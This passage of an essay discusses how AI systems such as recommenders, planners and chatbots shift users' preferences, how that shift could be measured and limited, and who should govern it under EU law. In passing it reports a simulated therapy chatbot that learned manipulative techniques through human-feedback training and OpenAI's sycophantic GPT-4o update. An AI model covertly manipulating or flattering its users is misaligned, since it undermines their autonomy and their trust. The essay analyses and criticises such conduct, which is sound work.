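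While the groups are seeing different things, a difference in their behaviour doesn't show whether the people themselves have changed. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's advertising researchers solved this problem. They wanted to know whether showing people more or worse adverts teaches them to ignore adverts. After an experiment lasting months, they treated both groups identically, so any remaining difference had to come from the earlier treatment's effect on the users.

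That result is available only at the end, so they also tracked the change as it happened. Each day they drew a new random group from users who normally saw the old version and gave it the new version for that day only. Both this group and the people who had seen the new version for weeks saw the same version that day, so comparing them shows how much the longer exposure had changed people so far. Plotting this difference over time gives the rate of change.

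In ten such experiments, people's willingness to click on adverts changed quickly at first and then levelled off. An average over a long period would therefore understate the top speed. For example, if an app eventually moves people 10 points and covers a tenth of the remaining distance each week, it moves them 1 point in the first week but averages 0.6 points a week over twelve weeks.

A clicking habit is still not a preference, and personalised feeds make changes in people harder to measure. The Chinese video platform's recommender kept what it had learned from the bedtime campaign, so the two groups would have kept seeing different videos after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that platforms should judge an intervention by its long-term effects on the whole system. To separate the change in people from the change in the recommender, a platform would also have to show both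 groups the same fixed set of videos for a while.

Surveys measure preferences more directly, but they also influence them. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form a preference while answering, so the wording and order of questions change it. If Maya's app asks her every Sunday whether she should eat less meat, she will think about meat every Sunday. A company can avoid this by surveying different people each week. With 2,500 people in each group and the standard deviation of 25 points assumed throughout, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 1.4 points, so a two-point shift would show up within a week.

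An average can still miss harm to a few users, as standard tests did with Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot. If an app moved 2 percent of its users by 40 points and the rest not at all, the average would rise by 0.8 points, within the margin of error.

### Measuring it for Maya

Maya can't be in both groups, so nobody will ever observe her baseline. Even her total movement is hard to measure. Suppose her weekly ratings vary around her real view with a standard deviation of 8 points, which is a guess, and her view rises by 2 points a week. The table shows how precisely we could estimate that rise from a straight line through her ratings:

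| Weekly ratings so far | Estimated rise per week, with 95 percent margin |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2 ± 5.0 points |
| 10 | 2 ± 1.7 points |
| 20 | 2 ± 0.6 points |

It takes ten ratings to be reasonably sure that she is moving at all, and by then she has moved 18 points. We would need even more ratings to tell 2 points a week from a permitted 1.5. A rate limit for individuals therefore has to be based on forecasts from people like Maya, or on things the assistant controls directly, such as how often it raises the subject. A sudden jump of 40 points is much easier to detect.

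Maya also uses more than one system. If her planner, her video app and her chatbot each keep to two points a week, together they can move her six. They would have to share one allowance, and their separate effects may not add up to the total. Suppose either the planner or the video app would have been enough to move her from 30 to 40. If only one of them were removed, she would still reach 40, so a test of each system separately would find no effect and both would pass, even though together they moved her 10 points. Only someone who could see what all the systems were doing would catch this, and that person would know a great deal about Maya.

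### Users who set their own limit

Maya could also use less of whatever is changing her. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user who does this. At each step, the user's opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her friends' opinions and, if she clicks, the recommended content. Whenever she finds that she has drifted further from her original opinion than she will accept, she becomes less likely to click.

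We can put Maya into their model with the weights from one of their simulations, which are 40 percent for her original opinion, 10 percent for her friends and 50 percent for the content. She and her friends start at 30, and the app always recommends content at 70. If everyone always clicks, they all end up at about 52. If Maya alone sets a tolerance of 10 points, the model predicts that she will eventually stop clicking altogether and settle at about 34. She ends up about four points above where she started because her friends, who are still clicking, influence her.

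Maya also loses everything she enjoyed about the app. Her score in the model is a weighted sum of how much content she consumes and how close she stays to her original opinion. With these numbers, cutting back improves her long-run score only if content gets less than about 26 percent of the weight.

This rule limits distance, as Kanwal and Tran's cap does. It also relies on Maya noticing how far she has moved, and the choice blindness experiments give us reason to doubt that she would. The model counts every departure from her original opinion as a loss, so it would pull her back from 45 even if she had thought it over and was glad to be there. She would need a way to accept a change and start clicking again, which Mollabagher and Naghizadeh leave for future work.

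## Who should set the limits when one system influences millions?

A user who sets her own limit protects only herself. Maya's planner may have ten million other users, and it may be shifting each one's preferences too little for anyone to notice. A shift that small hardly wrongs any one person, but when one system pushes everyone the same way, it can decide a vote, make people more alike, and give whoever chose the direction power over public opinion. European law already restricts some of the methods such a system may use, but not how fast it may shift preferences. Users, developers and public bodies can each control part of the problem, but I don't think any of them should choose which preferences the system moves everyone toward.

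### What scale adds

Suppose the ten million users' agreement with "I should eat less meat" follows a bell curve around 50, with the standard deviation of 25 points assumed throughout. The planner moves everyone up by one point. No user could detect the change in her own ratings, and she would have little to complain about if she could. But about 160,000 people would cross the midpoint from disagreeing to agreeing, which could be enough to decide a close referendum on a meat tax.

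Human persuaders reach large audiences too, but there are many of them and they make different mistakes. If a thousand cookery teachers each independently push their pupils about 5 points too far in one direction or the other, the errors nearly cancel, typically moving the average pupil by less than 0.2 points. If one planner serves all the users, a 5-point error moves the average user by 5 points. Having several companies may not help much, since their systems can share a slant, as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment on values.

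Pulling everyone toward a shared target makes people more alike, while a uniform push preserves their differences. If the planner moves everyone a fifth of the way toward 70, Maya goes from 30 to 38, a committed vegetarian drops from 95 to 90, and the standard deviation shrinks from 25 to 20. A planner that aimed at what each person would endorse should reduce these differences less, because people's reflective views differ. But a single model would estimate all those views, so if it gave too much weight to arguments about the climate, it would set the targets too high for millions of people at once.

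Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, compare this with "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm and can end up worse off as a group, even if it makes each of them more accurate. They cite experiments in which generative AI improved individual stories and ideas but made them more alike overall. They worry about this because a society needs people who think differently to catch its mistakes. If nearly everyone is at 70, few people at 30 can point out what the rest have overlooked.

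Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's article makes an argument and presents no new data. They don't think a loss of variety is inevitable, because people ask different questions, some distrust algorithms, and developers could offer personalised models or models from different cultures. AI advice might even increase variety by reaching people who had no access to experts. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how often people let an AI make up their minds for them rather than asking it for information.

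Whoever chooses the target also has political power. If a feed can shift political attitudes within weeks, as X's did, the company that runs it has influence that nobody voted for. This is true even if the company wants only engagement, because whatever it rewards will favour some views over others. Even if the company is right about meat, the same few people would still choose the next target, and they might be wrong about that one.

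### Can a whole society lock in?

Lock-in can happen to one person, as when a planner keeps Maya away from a good lentil curry. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use the word for a society in which one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and stays that way. They are concerned about a feedback loop in which AI models learn from what people write, influence those people, and then learn from what they write under that influence.

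Their mathematical model has N members, one AI and N − 1 people, who all estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes her own imperfect measurements. At every step the AI combines everybody's current beliefs and announces the result, and each person combines the announcement with her measurements. Nobody corrects for her own opinion already being in the announcement, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly.

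Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as no less reliable than it claims to be, and a lower weight means discounting it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will fail to settle on the truth if

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which the weight of old evidence changes each time it passes from the AI to the people and back. At 0.9, old evidence loses weight on every round trip, and new measurements eventually correct the early errors. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4. Old evidence then quadruples in weight on every round trip, so new measurements can't correct the early errors and the group becomes more and more confident in a wrong answer.

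Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, since with 100 people it requires only that both weights exceed 0.1. Whether it is weak depends on how the AI combines beliefs. As they note, people usually give each opinion less weight when there are more opinions. If the AI simply averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition reduces to λ₂ > 1. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves, however many users there are. The people in the model also never talk to one another, and they are estimating a quantity that has a true value, which a belief like "I should eat less meat" may not have.

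The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 artificial people played by a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. They held views on four questions from an internet debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round, the artificial people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On all four questions, their views eventually clustered near one extreme. But language models may defer to an authority more readily than people do, and the simulation included no new evidence to test the group's beliefs.

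The data from real users are harder to interpret. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a site that mirrored ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts in the users' messages, picked out the 2.5 percent most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. They expected variety to fall over time, and to fall faster whenever the site switched to a version of the model trained on newer human data.

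The first prediction had mixed results. Variety in these value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The second prediction had stronger support, because the trend in variety turned downward at all three version changes with usable data, although the result for one of them was unclear under other measures of variety. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users, all six of their measures declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

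Qiu and colleagues describe this as early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at some tasks, so that people bring it more of those and fewer others. The messages also show only what people talked about, and someone could discuss fewer moral topics with a chatbot without changing her moral beliefs. The study gives a reason to look for a feedback loop, but it doesn't establish that one is narrowing people's values. The researchers suggest that AI companies could find out by running randomised experiments on their own chatbots.

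If such a loop exists, it will be hard to break. A developer can filter AI-written text out of its training data, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that the remaining text will come from people whose views an AI has already shaped. The loop would also be a problem for any speed limit that depends on a baseline. Maya's course "without the assistant" includes her sister's example, so if her sister talks to the same assistant every day, that course already contains some of its influence.

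### What people say they want

Many people don't want an AI to influence them at all, although it's hard to say how many. *What Do People Actually Want From AI* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. An earlier survey had asked them to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI should always behave. In 18 percent of the answers, the person objected to an AI that advances a position or tries to influence its users. The next most common objection, to an AI that behaves like a human, appeared in 5 percent. Only 12 people wanted an AI that influences users.

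The survey didn't ask about influence, and nearly all of the other 82 percent just didn't mention it, so we can't infer that they would accept it. But the 18 percent includes people who complained only that AI is biased, which is a different objection. Sorting the answers also took judgement, and two people who sorted them independently agreed only moderately.

The reasons people gave are at least as useful as the count. Some wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human". Others feared bias, with some thinking models too Western and some thinking them too "woke". They named designers, companies, governments and religious bodies as possibly responsible, which covers almost everyone who might set a limit on users' behalf.

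Nearly half of the respondents (49 percent) asked for truthfulness, which can conflict with the wish not to be influenced. If Maya asks how much damage beef does to the climate, a true answer may move her 15 points. People who object to influence may mean that the assistant shouldn't be *trying* to move her, and probably don't mean that it should refuse to answer. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure experiment, people who learned the chatbot's purpose found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign than people who knew only that it was an AI.

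### What current rules limit

The main European rule against manipulation is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break it down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
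3. These techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company can break it without intending to manipulate anyone. The Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques because training on human feedback rewards them, as Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist did.

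The fourth condition leaves many hidden techniques outside the ban. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people to quit smoking. The Commission considers this outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. By the same reasoning, a planner that silently hides meat dishes is probably outside it too, as long as Maya stays healthy. Even the faked slaughterhouse video might be, though the Act separately requires whoever uses a deepfake to disclose it. So European law, at least in this ban, comes close to accepting hidden methods if they steer people in a good enough direction. Consumer and data protection law still apply.

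Speed isn't one of the four conditions, but it can matter indirectly because the Commission counts cumulative effects and treats lasting or irreversible harm as more serious. The Commission also considers how many people are affected, but the effect on each individual must still be significant. A one-point shift in ten million people therefore falls outside the rule, even if it changes an election.

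These guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). Amendments that took effect in July 2026 added bans to Article 5, but these concern AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator.

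Since August, Article 50 of the same Act has required providers to tell people that a chatbot is an AI. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, people must know by the time the interaction begins, unless it is obvious that they are dealing with an AI. Providers don't have to disclose the AI's aim, which is the information that halved persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, under which an advertisement must name its sponsor and, if personal data was used to target it, explain how its audience was selected. Those rules don't cover chatbots. A company could also misreport its chatbot's aim, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

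A bigger gap is that the ban protects people's behaviour but not their preferences. The draft Act had the same gap when Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) commented on it in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. They argue that a system could distort someone's preferences now and change her behaviour only much later, when the cause would be hard to trace. They propose banning AI systems that "purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" preferences. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by counting interference with how people form opinions and beliefs, but only where it affects a decision.

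The proposal would be an improvement. It would probably cover the silent filter, which changes Maya's tastes long before it harms her. But it defines preferences so broadly that they include automatic likes and dislikes, which advertisers have always tried to change. Its reach would therefore depend almost entirely on how "manipulate" is defined. Regulators would also struggle to prove that one person's preferences had changed, so they would have to judge a system mostly by its methods.

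Companies have also made commitments. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour the company wants from its model, asks Claude to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". After its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI committed to letting concerns about model behaviour block a release. Neither commitment sets a numerical limit on how far or how fast a model may shift its users' preferences.

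| Rule or proposal | What it limits | Where speed comes in |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative or deceptive means, if they distort behaviour and cause significant harm | Indirectly, through lasting or accumulated harm |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Concealing that a chatbot is an AI | Nowhere |
| Franklin and colleagues' proposal | Purposeful manipulation of preferences | Nowhere |
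| Anthropic's commitment | Deceptive, unethical or unsafe actions | Nowhere |
| OpenAI's commitment | Release of models with worrying behaviour | Nowhere |

The European Union's Digital Services Act addresses effects on society as a whole by requiring very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including those from recommender systems. A regulator could ask a platform to treat a mass shift in opinion as such a risk. But the Act regulates online intermediaries, and a company that offers only a chatbot or a meal planner may not be one.

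### The user, the developer or a public body

Maya has the best claim to decide where her own views should go. She could choose which subjects the planner may raise, how hard it may argue, and where it should stop. If ten million people made these choices for themselves, there would be no single target for anyone to control.

Maya's choices don't cover the effects on everyone else. All ten million users might reasonably accept a one-point shift and together change a law that binds people who have never used the planner. A livestock farmer who loses his business to a meat tax can't protect himself by adjusting Maya's settings. Most users will also keep the default settings, as employees do with pension plans, so whoever writes the defaults will in practice set most of the limits. These objections show that users' control isn't sufficient, but not that anyone else may overrule Maya about her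 own views. A default that leaves the planner with no target would spread influence more widely than one that aims at 70.

Unlike a user, the developer can compare random groups of people and can change the system the same day. It needs the comparison because detecting a one-point shift to within half a point takes about 19,000 people in each group. But it would be judging its own conduct, and it may earn more from the influence it is supposed to restrain. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object to Anthropic's use of the word "constitution" because they argue that such language can obscure who holds the power to shape an AI's behaviour and who is accountable for it. A company can rewrite its own document, so it is not bound the way a government is bound by a country's constitution.

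Competition can discourage flattery obvious enough to annoy users, since they can leave. It doesn't prevent a shift of one point, which no user can see, or a slant that all the competing systems share. A published commitment is a more convincing safeguard because it gives outsiders something to check. Anyone who catches Claude deceiving a user can quote Anthropic's own words back to the company. How much this helps depends on what outsiders can observe, and at present only the developer can observe the average shift across its users.

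A public body could demand those figures and act for the farmer as well as for Maya, but it is also the most dangerous candidate to set the limits. A government has an obvious interest in what people come to believe, and if it regulated how far an AI may change their minds, it could call its opponents' arguments manipulation. Even an honest regulator would tend to protect whatever most people already believe. In the 1780s, for example, a cap on how fast campaigners could turn Britons against the slave trade would have protected the trade.

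The usual answer is that a regulator can enforce rules that don't depend on the subject. It can forbid faked videos whether they show a slaughterhouse or a starving farmer, and it can require a chatbot to disclose its aim whichever side it takes. I find this persuasive for rules about means, but much less so for a test of harm, because someone has to decide what counts as harm. The Commission could excuse the chatbot that covertly discouraged smoking because hardly anyone disputes that smoking is bad for people. If the chatbot covertly promoted vegetarianism or religious faith, officials applying the same test would have to decide whether adopting either makes people better off.

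So a regulator should have more power to make companies disclose their influence than to decide how much influence is right. Suppose the planner's maker had to measure how the planner changed users' views about meat, let independent auditors check the figure, and publish it every year. Nobody would have to decide beforehand that a one-point shift was acceptable and a two-point shift was not. The farmer could read that the planner had moved ten million people one point toward eating less meat and complain to his representative. Maya's sister could write to a newspaper to defend the planner, and Maya could ask the company what it had been trying to do.
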